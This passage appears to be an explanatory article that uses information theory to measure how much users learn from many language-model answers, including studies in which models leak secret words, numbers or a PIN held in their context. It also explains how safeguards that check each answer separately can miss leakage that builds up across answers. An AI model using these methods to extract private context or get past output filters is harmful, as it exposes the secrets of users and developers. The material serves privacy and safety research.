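# How much a user can learn from many model answers, and what can be proved about the leak

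## What is measured when a user questions a model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. Someone who asks many questions and combines the answers can learn more than any single answer reveals, possibly including information that another person wanted to keep private or that the model's developer did not want to release. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and how messages reduce it, provides units for measuring what the user learns. Computer scientists apply it to programs in the field of quantitative information flow, which assesses how much information passes from a system's inputs to its visible outputs. Some systems exist to release information. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) contrasts a census, which exists to publish population trends, with electronic voting,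 where the final tally should reveal nothing undue about any one ballot.

Researchers can measure how much information a model's answers reveal by collecting them and checking what a reader infers from them. It is much harder to prove in advance that the amount will stay under a limit whatever the user asks. Differential privacy, the best-developed theory of such limits, restricts how much any output can depend on one record in a dataset.

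### The model as a channel

Call the secret X. It is whatever the user is uncertain about and the answers may reveal: a password, a diagnosis, the solution to a technical problem. Before asking anything the user has a prior, a probability for each value that X might take. The user then sends queries and reads the answers, Y, and revises the prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y)

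The model is represented by the term p(y | x), the probability of getting answer y when the secret is x. These probabilities form a table called a channel, with a row for each value of the secret and a column for each possible answer, where every row adds up to 1. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used channels to describe telegraph and telephone lines on which noise sometimes turns one symbol into another. Later work on information flow also uses channels, but the sender is a system that holds a secret. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) defines leakage by comparing how vulnerable the secret is before and after someone observes the output.

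Language models can be described this way because their replies are partly random. A model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and draws from them, so the same prompt can produce different replies. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a function from a prompt and a context to a probability distribution over replies. The context is the other text the model has, such as standing instructions or a user's files. In each of k rounds of the paper's formal set-up, the user picks a prompt and receives one reply drawn from the distribution. The user then guesses some property of the context. If the prompts stay fixed and the context varies, the function is a channel from contexts to replies, and Y is the list of all k answers. If all the rows of the table are identical, the answers have the same probabilities whatever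 the secret is, and the user learns nothing from them.

### Entropy, and how much of it an answer removes

Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all values of X, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has one bit of entropy. A secret with n equally likely values has log₂ n bits, the maximum for n values, and a secret that the user already knows has zero. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy, so four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have 1.75 bits, while four equally likely values have 2. In this example, someone who asks yes-or-no questions about the values, from most to least likely, needs 1.75 questions on average to find the right one.

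Suppose an assistant's context contains the name of the city where a company will open its next office, and a user thinks eight cities are equally likely. Each city has prior probability 1/8, so the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Four of the eight are on the coast. The user asks whether the new office will be on the coast, and the assistant truthfully answers yes. Bayes' rule now gives each coastal city probability (1/8 × 1) / (1/2) = 1/4 and each inland city zero. The entropy is now log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and it would also have been 2 bits if the answer had been no.

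Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains after the answer, averaged over the answers the user might get:

H(X | Y) = Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y)

In the example it is 2 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the average uncertainty after:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

In this example, the mutual information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the answers are statistically independent of the secret. It is also symmetric, so the answers carry as many bits about the secret as the secret does about the answers.

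An average can hide how much a single answer reveals. Suppose the user asks whether the office will be in Lisbon, one of the eight cities. A "yes" has probability 1/8 and removes all 3 bits of uncertainty. A "no" leaves seven cities, or 2.81 bits, so it removes only 0.19. The average is 0.54 bits, about half that of the question about the sea, even though only the Lisbon question can reveal the secret in one answer. According to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), Smith objected to mutual information for this reason, since an average suits a communication line in constant use better than an attacker who sees one output. Smith instead proposed min-entropy leakage, which measures the chance of guessing the secret correctly.

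Answers can also be wrong. Shannon worked out the case of a line that carries 0 and 1 equally often and garbles one symbol in a hundred. Each symbol would convey 1 bit if the line made no errors. From this he subtracted the uncertainty that remains once a symbol has arrived, −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) = 0.081 bits, which leaves 0.919. Subtracting the error rate instead would give 0.99 bits, but the same method would give half a bit for a line that got half its symbols wrong, even though the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. The same arithmetic holds for an assistant that gives the wrong answer about the sea one time in a hundred. Its answer gives the user 0.919 bits and leaves 2.081 to find.

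One more quantity is needed because a single answer can leave a user *less* certain than before, although the average over answers cannot. Take a user who is 90% sure that a colleague is in London and otherwise expects Paris, and who then reads a reply nine times likelier if the colleague is in Paris. The posterior is an even split, and the entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1. Yet the user has plainly learned something. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, captures this by measuring how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

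D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ ( P(x) / Q(x) )

With the posterior as P and the prior as Q, the KL divergence for the reply about the colleague is 0.74 bits. For the answer about the sea, it is 4 × 1/4 × log₂((1/4)/(1/8)) = 1 bit, as before. Averaged over all answers, the divergence of posterior from prior equals the mutual information. The order of the two distributions matters, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. If one coin is fair and another always lands heads, D(always heads ‖ fair) is 1 bit, but D(fair ‖ always heads) is infinite because only the fair coin can land tails. KL divergence can also compare two rows of a channel, and it then measures how easily a reader could tell one value of the secret from another by the answers.

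### What processing the answers can and cannot add

Users do things with answers. They compare them, translate them, count words, or feed them to another program. None of this adds information about the secret. If Z is the result of any operation on Y, and the operation has no other access to X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the data-processing inequality. Shannon stated an early form of it in an appendix, for any operation on a received signal, including operations with a random element. Suppose the assistant's answer had narrowed the eight cities to two, a gain of 2 bits, and the user wrote down only "coastal", which is worth 1 bit. Further work on the note can't recover the other bit. Processing can make information easier to use, which may matter most to a person with limited time, but it can't increase the amount of information.

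A further question to the model violates the condition about other access because it uses the channel again, so the inequality for the old answers does not cover it. What the user knows from elsewhere belongs in the prior from the start. The same condition applies to a developer's safeguards. A filter cannot increase the leak if it rewrites replies without reference to the secret. But if it compares each reply with the secret, it has its own access to X, and the fact that it blocked a reply can carry information.

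### A training record, a text in the context, a fact about the world

The formulas are indifferent to what X is. Proofs are not, and three cases need separate treatment.

X may be a record in the training data (the text from which the model learned), such as one person's email, or only whether that email was in the data. The channel then runs from the record through training to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and on to the answers. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models emit some of their training text word for word. The amount grew with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the data, and the length of the prompt, so what a researcher finds depends partly on the prompts used. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds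 of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter about their particular dataset. For the largest model, that comes to 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. By the data-processing inequality, answers computed from the parameters cannot carry more information about the dataset than the parameters do, but this ceiling does not protect any single email, because an email is far smaller than 675 megabytes.

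X may instead be a text in the model's context, like the name of the city above. The parameters do not change, and the text need only be present during the conversation. This channel is unusually easy to study because an experimenter can swap one text for another and observe how the replies change. Doing the same for a training record requires retraining the model without it.

Or X may be a fact about the world that the model has learned, such as the melting point of an alloy. Morris and colleagues distinguish this case from a training record by separating what a model contains about a specific dataset (unintended memorization) from what it contains about the process that generated the data (generalization). The melting point does not vary, so the probabilities can only describe the user's ignorance. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) therefore starts from the user's beliefs about the possible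 answers to a question and compares their entropy before and after the model's replies, counting only the answers that the user is not supposed to obtain. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, likewise started from what the experimenter knew beforehand when he applied Shannon's measure to scientific experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge. The number of bits a user gains from a reply depends on what that user already knows, so a student may learn a good deal from a reply that gives a metallurgist no new information.

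### Measurements and bounds

A measurement of leakage records what one method recovered from the answers, while a bound is a limit that no method can exceed. Experiments with secrets placed in the model's context show how much the two can differ.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word appeared in none of the stories. A model then read two stories and had to pick the one that went with a given word, where guessing succeeds half the time. For stories by Meta's Llama 4, it succeeded 79% of the time. At that 21% error rate, Shannon's formula gives at least 0.26 bits of information about which story belongs to the word. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, succeeded 78% of the time on its own stories, which gives at least 0.23 bits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read the same stories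 and succeeded 87% of the time, which gives at least 0.43 bits, so DeepSeek had missed nearly half of the information that Claude found.

Accuracy below one half is also informative. Given a stricter instruction to avoid every association with the word, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote stories that it then matched correctly only 9% of the time. Anyone who reversed its choices would have been right 91% of the time, which corresponds to 0.57 bits of information.

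Fairoze and colleagues report uncertainty directly in bits. They put random numbers in the contexts of eight commercial models, told the models to keep them secret, and sent ordinary requests. A reader program then used the replies to assign probabilities to the digits. The score for each digit is the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the program gave to the true digit, and these scores are added up over the digits. A two-digit number starts at log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The score was still 6.62 after replies from OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano, but 0.54 after replies from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Apart from sampling error, the score can overstate the remaining uncertainty but not understate it, because it includes the KL divergence between the correct posterior and the program's probabilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, the best score was 2.06 bits, yet the best reader program named the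 whole number correctly in every test. Hardly any real uncertainty can have been left, so most of the 2.06 bits came from the program's poor probabilities.

A result at chance level needs the same caution. Holtzman and West found no leakage in short jokes, where models tended to fall back on stock material. Claude Opus 4.6 told one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words and a different stock joke for the other four. It also told the second joke when it had no secret. The matching test came out near 50%. But if the model split the words this way every time, the choice of joke would carry 0.84 bits about the word. One joke per word is too few to show whether the model would repeat the split.

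A bound requires an argument that covers every possible reader. If an answer can only be "yes" or "no", its mutual information with the secret cannot exceed its entropy, which is at most 1 bit. Counting possible answers gives no useful bound for a story. If each of its 450 words could be any of 10,000, the limit is about 6,000 bits, while a secret chosen from 15 words contains at most 3.9 bits.

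## How information adds up over several answers

A second answer can remove only the uncertainty that the first left. In the eight-city example, the answer about the sea reduced the user's uncertainty from 3 bits to 2. Suppose that two of the four coastal cities and two of the four inland ones are national capitals. If the user then asks whether the office will be in a capital, a truthful answer removes another bit. A second truthful answer about the sea would remove nothing.

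### The chain rule

Conditional mutual information measures the average gain from a new answer for someone who already has the earlier ones. For two answers,

I(X; Y₂ | Y₁) = H(X | Y₁) − H(X | Y₁, Y₂)

The chain rule adds these gains up:

I(X; Y₁, …, Yₖ) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(X; Yₖ | Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁)

The rule holds because the entropy left after one answer is the starting point for the next, so the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving only the first and last. Changing the order of the answers changes the gain from each answer but not the sum. No gain can be negative, so another answer never lowers the total. The rule also covers adaptive queries, which the user chooses based on earlier answers.

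The gain from answer j splits into three terms. With B standing for all the answers before it,

I(X; Yⱼ | B) = I(X; Yⱼ) − I(Yⱼ; B) + I(Yⱼ; B | X)

The first term is the information that answer j alone gives about the secret, the second is the answer's overlap with the earlier answers, and the third is its remaining dependence on them once the secret is fixed. The proof applies the chain rule to I(Yⱼ; X, B), the information that the secret and the earlier answers together give about answer j. Taking B first gives I(Yⱼ; B) + I(Yⱼ; X | B), and taking X first gives I(Yⱼ; X) + I(Yⱼ; B | X). These sums are equal, and solving for I(Yⱼ; X | B) gives the formula.

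Two answers can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the secret. The overlap term counts all resemblance as redundancy, and the third term corrects for this. Statisticians face the same problem when they choose which measurements to feed into a classifier. The survey *Feature Selection* (2016) describes criteria that score a measurement higher for relevance and lower for redundancy with those already chosen. One of them, Conditional Infomax Feature Extraction, also accounts for redundancy within each class.

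### Two answers that overlap

Suppose the secret X is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the user considers yes and no equally likely, so H(X) is 1 bit. Two sources each answer correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. One answer gives the user 1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits.

The two answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. When they agree, the user can be 94% sure of the truth, which leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty. In the other 32% of cases they contradict each other and the whole bit remains. The average remainder is 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.54 bits, so the two answers together give 0.46 bits, less than the 0.56 bits obtained by adding what each gives separately. The difference of 0.10 bits is overlap, because someone who has read the first answer can predict the second better than chance when both are usually correct. The third term is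 zero here because the errors are independent. A third source of the same quality would add only 0.13 bits.

If answers are independent given the secret, the total information they carry about it cannot exceed the sum of what each carries alone. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) derives this for a reader who takes several noisy samples of a printed word. By the chain rule, each new sample adds the difference between its entropy before the word is known and its entropy once the word is known. Knowing the earlier samples can only lower the first entropy, and the independence assumption leaves the second unchanged. So if a language model's answers meet this assumption and each carries at most b bits about the secret, k answers carry at most kb bits.

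### Two answers that are worthless apart

That limit fails without the independence assumption. For example, the secret might be whether two fair coin tosses match, with one answer revealing the first toss and another revealing the second. Each answer alone gives 0 bits about the secret, because the chance of a match stays at one half, but together they reveal it and give 1 bit. In the formula for the second answer, the first term is 0, and the overlap is also 0 because knowing one toss doesn't help predict the other. The third term is 1 because anyone who knows whether the tosses match can work out the second from the first.

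*A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) describes a related case, in which a variable that is pure noise adds information by decoding another variable. Suppose a secret digit is added to a random digit, and one reply gives the last digit of the sum while another gives the random digit. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the secret, because each is equally likely to show any digit whatever the secret is. Subtracting the second reply from the first, modulo 10, recovers the secret, a gain of 3.32 bits.

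The effect can extend over any number of answers. If the secret is whether the number of heads among twenty coins is even, and each answer reveals one coin, the first nineteen answers together give 0 bits about the secret and the twentieth gives 1. A safeguard that measures each answer separately would find no leakage in any of the twenty. A developer who limits forbidden knowledge answer by answer has to account for this.

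One remedy is to define the secret more broadly. If X is the results of both coins, not just whether they match, each answer gives 1 bit and the two together give 2, which is no more than the sum. The same approach works for a text in a model's context. If the user fixes the prompts in advance and sends each in a fresh conversation, the model draws its replies independently given the whole context. The user then can't learn more about any property of the context than the sum of what each reply alone reveals about the whole context. This limit is looser because it also counts bits that nobody needs to protect.

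### Asking the same model again

A user can also send one prompt many times. Within one conversation, earlier replies become part of the prompt and influence later ones. In fresh conversations the answers are independent, and *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) uses the law of large numbers to show that the share of each answer approaches the probability that the model gives it. Unlimited repetition in fresh conversations therefore reveals the model's answer distribution for that prompt. By the data-processing inequality, the answers cannot carry more information about the secret than that distribution does.

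How restrictive this ceiling is depends on the secret. Suppose the company's assistant has the name of the city in its context and answers the question about the sea correctly with probability 0.8, drawing each answer independently. Its answers then follow either an 80/20 or a 20/80 split, depending on which answer is correct. A user who knows this can tell the two apart after enough repeats and learn the whole bit. A 51/49 split would also reveal the bit, but only after far more repeats.

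When a user asks about a fact about the world, the model's distribution over answers depends on what the model has learned, which may be wrong. A model might answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly because it always gives the right answer to four in five questions and always gives the wrong answer to the rest. Its first answer to a question gives the user 0.28 bits, as before, but asking the same question again adds 0 bits because the answer never changes.

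Real models fall between these cases, so the accuracy of a single answer does not determine the effect of repetition. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) plots five cases in which a single call is right 75% of the time. The accuracy of a majority vote stays level in one, falls in another, and dips before recovering in a third. According to *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), when there are two possible answers, the vote's accuracy approaches a limit as the number of calls grows. That limit is the share of questions on which the model is right more than half the time, plus half the share on which it is right exactly half the time. For example, a model that is always right on 60% of questions and right 37.5% of the time on each of the others has a single-call accuracy of 75%, but the accuracy of its vote falls toward 60%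 as calls are added.

Yet the draws in that last example contain the whole answer. A user who knew how the model tends to answer could accept its answer when all draws agree and take the minority answer when they do not. The vote is only one way of processing the answers, and it discards this information, so its accuracy can fall while the information in the answers rises.

A vote over repeated answers settles quickly if one answer has a clear lead. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with m possible answers and a lead of γ in probability, a vote over K draws returns the model's most probable answer with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2). For four answers and a lead of 0.2, 286 draws are enough to make this probability at least 99%. Halving the lead quadruples the number of draws needed. If the most probable answer is false, extra samples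 only make the vote more likely to return it, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) observes.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, measured the levelling-off on competition mathematics by drawing 256 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The accuracy of the majority vote stopped rising after about 20 samples, while the chance that at least one sample was right kept growing. They use the chain rule to explain the plateau, arguing that later samples mostly repeat earlier wrong answers, so the information each one adds to the earlier ones approaches zero. Their derivation treats the correct answer as fixed by the question, which taken literally makes every mutual information zero. The argument works if the probabilities describe the uncertainty of someone who does not yet know the answer. Even then, later samples can still help a user who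 can check solutions, but not one who can only count votes.

Rare answers matter for the same reason after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. The usual test checks a single reply, built by choosing the most likely next word at each step. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises this test and finds that leakage grows over repeated random draws. A reply with a 1% chance of appearing in each draw has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws.

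### Asking several models

Different models have different answer distributions, so asking a second one can take a user past the ceiling of the first. The gain depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, analyse true-or-false statements, with both values equally likely. Once the truth is known, a model's answer determines whether it erred, and the error determines the answer. They can therefore write the third term of the decomposition in terms of errors. If E₂ marks an error by the new model and E₁ an error by the first, and if the errors do not depend on whether the statement is true or false, the gain is

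I(X; Y₂ | Y₁) = I(X; Y₂) − I(Y₁; Y₂) + I(E₁; E₂)

If errors depend on the truth value, the sum includes a correction term. If there are several earlier models, their answers replace Y₁ and their errors replace E₁.

The term for dependence between errors has a plus sign, which makes it look as if shared mistakes help. The table shows the gain from a second model when both models are right 80% of the time.

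| Errors of the two models | Alone | Overlap | Dependence of errors | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same statements | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Never on the same statement | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

The plus term is largest when the two models make identical errors, but the overlap grows even more and cancels the gain. If their errors never coincide, the second model adds more information than it would give alone, because agreement then proves that both are right.

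Turkmen and colleagues used the estimated gain to choose among 12 models on medical exam questions, which they turned into 8,366 true-or-false statements. Their best selection had five models and was wrong on 16.3% of the statements, compared with 17.0% for models selected by accuracy alone. A rule that used only the first two terms picked weak models early because they added variety, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The most accurate single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong on about 16.9%, so the improvement over using one model was also small.

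### The error floor

Turkmen and colleagues also ask what happens with endlessly many models of equal accuracy. They assign each model a hidden score on each question,

Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ

where U is common to all models and can stand for how easy the question is, and ξⱼ belongs to model j alone. Both follow the standard bell curve. The model errs when its score falls below a threshold, which they set so that each model is right with probability α. The number ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores of any two models, called the latent correlation.

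For a question with a given U, the models err independently, all with the same probability. As their number grows, the share of wrong answers approaches this probability, and the majority is wrong if it exceeds one half. That happens when U lies below Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ, where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The remaining error is therefore

Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ )

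With an accuracy of 80% and a latent correlation ρ of 0.5, the error floor is Φ(−0.84/0.71) = Φ(−1.19), or about 11.7%. Turkmen and colleagues show that no other way of combining the answers does better in this setting. The floor disappears as ρ approaches 0 and rises towards the 20% error of a single model as ρ approaches 1. They measured an average latent correlation of 0.90 among models classifying film reviews as positive or negative. At that value, combining infinitely many models that each misclassify 6% of reviews would still give an error rate of 5.1%.

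The latent correlation is larger than the plain correlation between errors recorded as 0 or 1. In the example with 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a plain correlation of about 0.3, so using the plain correlation in the formula makes the floor too low. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that this mistake caused an error of an order of magnitude in Chen's earlier analysis of how often many models fail together.

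Chen objects mainly to the bell curve itself. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The one-factor model with the measured latent correlation of 0.78 predicts 2.1%, and a version with a separate correlation for every pair of models predicts 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above both predictions. Chen attributes the gap to problems that every model fails, and says pairwise correlations can't determine how many there are. The same thing happens in the coin example if three models each err half the time, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three fail together on one question in eight. If the number of errors on each question is always even, all three never fail together, although the pairwise correlations are still zero.

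This objection does not necessarily mean the floor should be higher, because Chen counts questions that every model gets wrong, while the floor is based on questions that most get wrong. Suppose all models fail together on 6.9% of questions and err independently 14.1% of the time on the rest. Each is then right 80% of the time, and any two have the same plain correlation as in the bell-curve example. With an unlimited number of such models, most would be wrong on 6.9% of questions, well under 11.7%. The floor thus depends on an assumption about joint errors that pairwise measurements cannot confirm. The assumption may be adequate for small groups. Turkmen and colleagues found that it reproduced how many of their 12 models erred at the same time, and in Chen's data the discrepancy grew with the number of models.

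### What 2026 measurements found

Numerical estimates allow a direct test because their errors can cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities, to 15 open-weight models and collected 2.51 million answers. They measured each error in powers of ten. If N errors have equal variance and every pair has plain correlation ρ, their average has the same variance as the average of

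N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent errors. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591 over the questions. Thirty such answers are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65 independent ones, and even an endless supply would be worth only 1/0.591 = 1.69. For repeated draws from one model the correlation was 0.906, which makes thirty worth 1.10.

The draws' errors were correlated because every draw shared the model's average error on each question, which resampling cannot remove. The draws did not influence one another; after Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted that average for each question in each run, almost no correlation remained. Averaging thirty draws reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the model's answers to each question had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Mixing models helped somewhat more, but none of 4,928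 mixtures did significantly better than the most accurate model. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest systems.

A group can still be useful when its answers are equivalent to only a few independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member clearly beat the panel. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt labelled shop products. They were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every one of them. The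 formula for effective votes gives the precision of an average and doesn't account for how unequal the members are.

Choosing models from different developers brings less independence than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from the probability that two models accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

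Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates on false claims, and ρ is the plain correlation. Diversity reduces only the second part. When claims were classified from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the rate of shared errors rose slightly.

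A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's lower score to these shared errors and conclude that no unsupervised rule could recover the correct answers. That conclusion goes further than their test, which tried only an equal vote. The weakest model scored 0.577 and its vote counted as much as Gemini's, so unequal accuracy probably explains part of the gap between the vote and Gemini.

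By the chain rule, all 15 answers together carry at least as much information as Gemini's answer alone, provided the user knows which model gave which answer. How much more they carry is hard to estimate, because fifteen answers with four options each can form about a billion patterns, and 305 questions cover only a tiny fraction of them. Turkmen and colleagues had this problem with 12 models and only two options. Their estimates became so noisy that using all 12 models gave worse results than using five.

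## Average bits and the chance of guessing right

The chain rule adds up average bits, but that average does not determine how likely the user is to guess the secret. Smith, who proposed min-entropy leakage, showed this with two short programs. Aarhus University's course slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce them.

### Two ways to leak a 64-bit secret

Suppose the secret is a 64-bit number and every value is equally likely. One program outputs the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise outputs 1. Another always outputs the last 9 bits of the secret.

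Neither program uses any randomness, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. For the second program that is 9 bits. For the first, the output 1 has probability 7/8 and each of the 2⁶¹ multiples of 8 has probability 2⁻⁶⁴, which gives

I(X; Y) = 7/8 · log₂(8/7) + 2⁶¹ · 2⁻⁶⁴ · 64 = 0.17 + 8 = 8.17 bits

By this measure the first program is slightly safer. Yet a user who reads its output can name the secret at least one time in eight. The second program's output leaves 2⁵⁵ equally likely values, so a guess has a chance of 2⁻⁵⁵, or about 1 in 36 quadrillion, of being right. Mutual information does not reflect this difference because it is an average, and disclosing 64 bits one time in eight adds 8 bits to that average, the same as disclosing 8 bits every time.

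Other standard measures do no better. Fano's inequality uses the remaining entropy to give a lower limit on the chance that a single guess is wrong. That limit is 86% for the first program, where the true figure is 87.5%, and 84% for the second, where a guess is almost certain to be wrong. The expected number of guesses needed to find the secret is even more misleading, because it is about 7 × 10¹⁸ for the first program and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for the second, which makes the first look about 400 times safer.

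### The best single guess

Smith's alternative starts from the chance that the user's best single guess is right, called the vulnerability of the secret. Before any answer it is the largest prior probability. Afterwards it is the largest posterior probability, averaged over the answers:

V(X) = maxₓ p(x)

V(X | Y) = Σ p(y) maxₓ p(x | y)

Min-entropy is −log₂ V, which puts this chance on a scale of bits. Min-entropy leakage is the amount by which the answers lower it:

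log₂ ( V(X | Y) / V(X) )

A leakage of ℓ bits therefore multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 2^ℓ. If a program uses no randomness and all secrets are equally likely, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The first program has 2⁶¹ + 1 outputs and leaks 61 bits, while the second has 2⁹ and leaks 9.

The same rule applies to the two questions about the eight cities. Asking about the sea gives 1 bit of mutual information and asking about Lisbon gives 0.54 bits, but each question has two possible answers, so each has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. Either question doubles the average chance of naming the city, from 1/8 to 1/4.

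The min-entropy leakage from a language model can be large. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, placed a four-digit PIN in a model's context and examined its output on unrelated tasks. Combining about 20 outputs identified the PIN in 24 of 50 trials, or 48%. A blind guess succeeds 0.01% of the time, so the outputs made a correct guess 4,800 times as likely, which corresponds to a leak of 12.2 of the PIN's 13.3 bits. Apart from sampling error, the true min-entropy leakage is at least this large, since a better method of guessing from the outputs could only raise the success rate. The mutual information could be much lower, because by Fano's inequality 5.4 bits would be enough for a 48% success rate.

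Min-entropy leakage also misses some of what a user can learn, because it measures only the improvement in the chance of guessing right. In the earlier example, the user is 90% sure that a colleague is in London and otherwise expects Paris. Suppose the model gives one reply 90% of the time if the colleague is in Paris and 10% of the time if the colleague is in London, and a second reply otherwise. After the first reply the two cities are equally likely, and after the second London is almost certain. London is still a best guess after either reply, and it is right 90% of the time, as before. The min-entropy leakage is therefore 0, although the mutual information is 0.21 bits.

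### When a guess need not be exact

Smith also compared the first program with a third, which always outputs everything except the last three bits of the secret. It has 2⁶¹ possible outputs and so leaks 61 bits, almost the same as the first. But its user can always narrow the secret to eight values and no further, while the first program's user learns the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise learns very little. Which program is more dangerous depends on what the user can do with a guess.

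*g-leakage* makes this explicit. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, describe it with a gain function g(w, x), which states how much the user gains from guess w when the secret is x. The best expected gain before and after the answers takes the place of vulnerability:

V_g(X) = max_w Σ p(x) g(w, x)

V_g(X | Y) = Σ p(y) max_w Σ p(x | y) g(w, x)

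The leakage is again the logarithm of the second divided by the first. If the gain is 1 for the exact secret and 0 for anything else, the result is min-entropy leakage.

If the user may try eight values, the user of the third program always succeeds, and the leakage is 61 bits. The user of the first program still succeeds only about one time in eight, so the leakage is 58 bits. Now suppose the user has one guess and may decline to make it, perhaps because a wrong guess would set off an alarm. Suppose also that declining is worth half as much as a correct guess. The user of the third program always declines, since a guess would be right only one time in eight, and the leakage is 0. The user of the first program guesses whenever the output reveals the secret, which raises the expected gain from 1/2 to 9/16, a leakage of 0.17 bits. Other gain functions reward a guess that is close to the secret,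 or one that identifies a single property of it.

Two leaks with the same ratio can still differ greatly in harm. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, a system holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of them. For an attacker who wants the complete list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an attacker who wants any one password, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both are leaks of 10 bits, so Alvim and colleagues also study the difference between the gains before and after the leak, which is negligible in the first case and 0.999 in the second.

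### A limit for every property of the secret

A developer rarely knows which gain function a user has, or which property of the secret the user wants. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, therefore let the user pursue any quantity U that is connected to the answers only through the secret. If the secret is the city of the new office, U could be the country, or the name of the likely landlord. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the answers can raise the chance of guessing any such U. Although the definition ranges over infinitely many quantities, the result is a short formula:

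L(X → Y) = log₂ Σ maxₓ p(y | x)

To compute maximal leakage from the channel table, one adds up the largest entry in each column and takes the logarithm of the sum. The prior affects the result only by determining which values of the secret are possible.

The proof that no U can do better takes a few steps. The chance of guessing U correctly from the answers is

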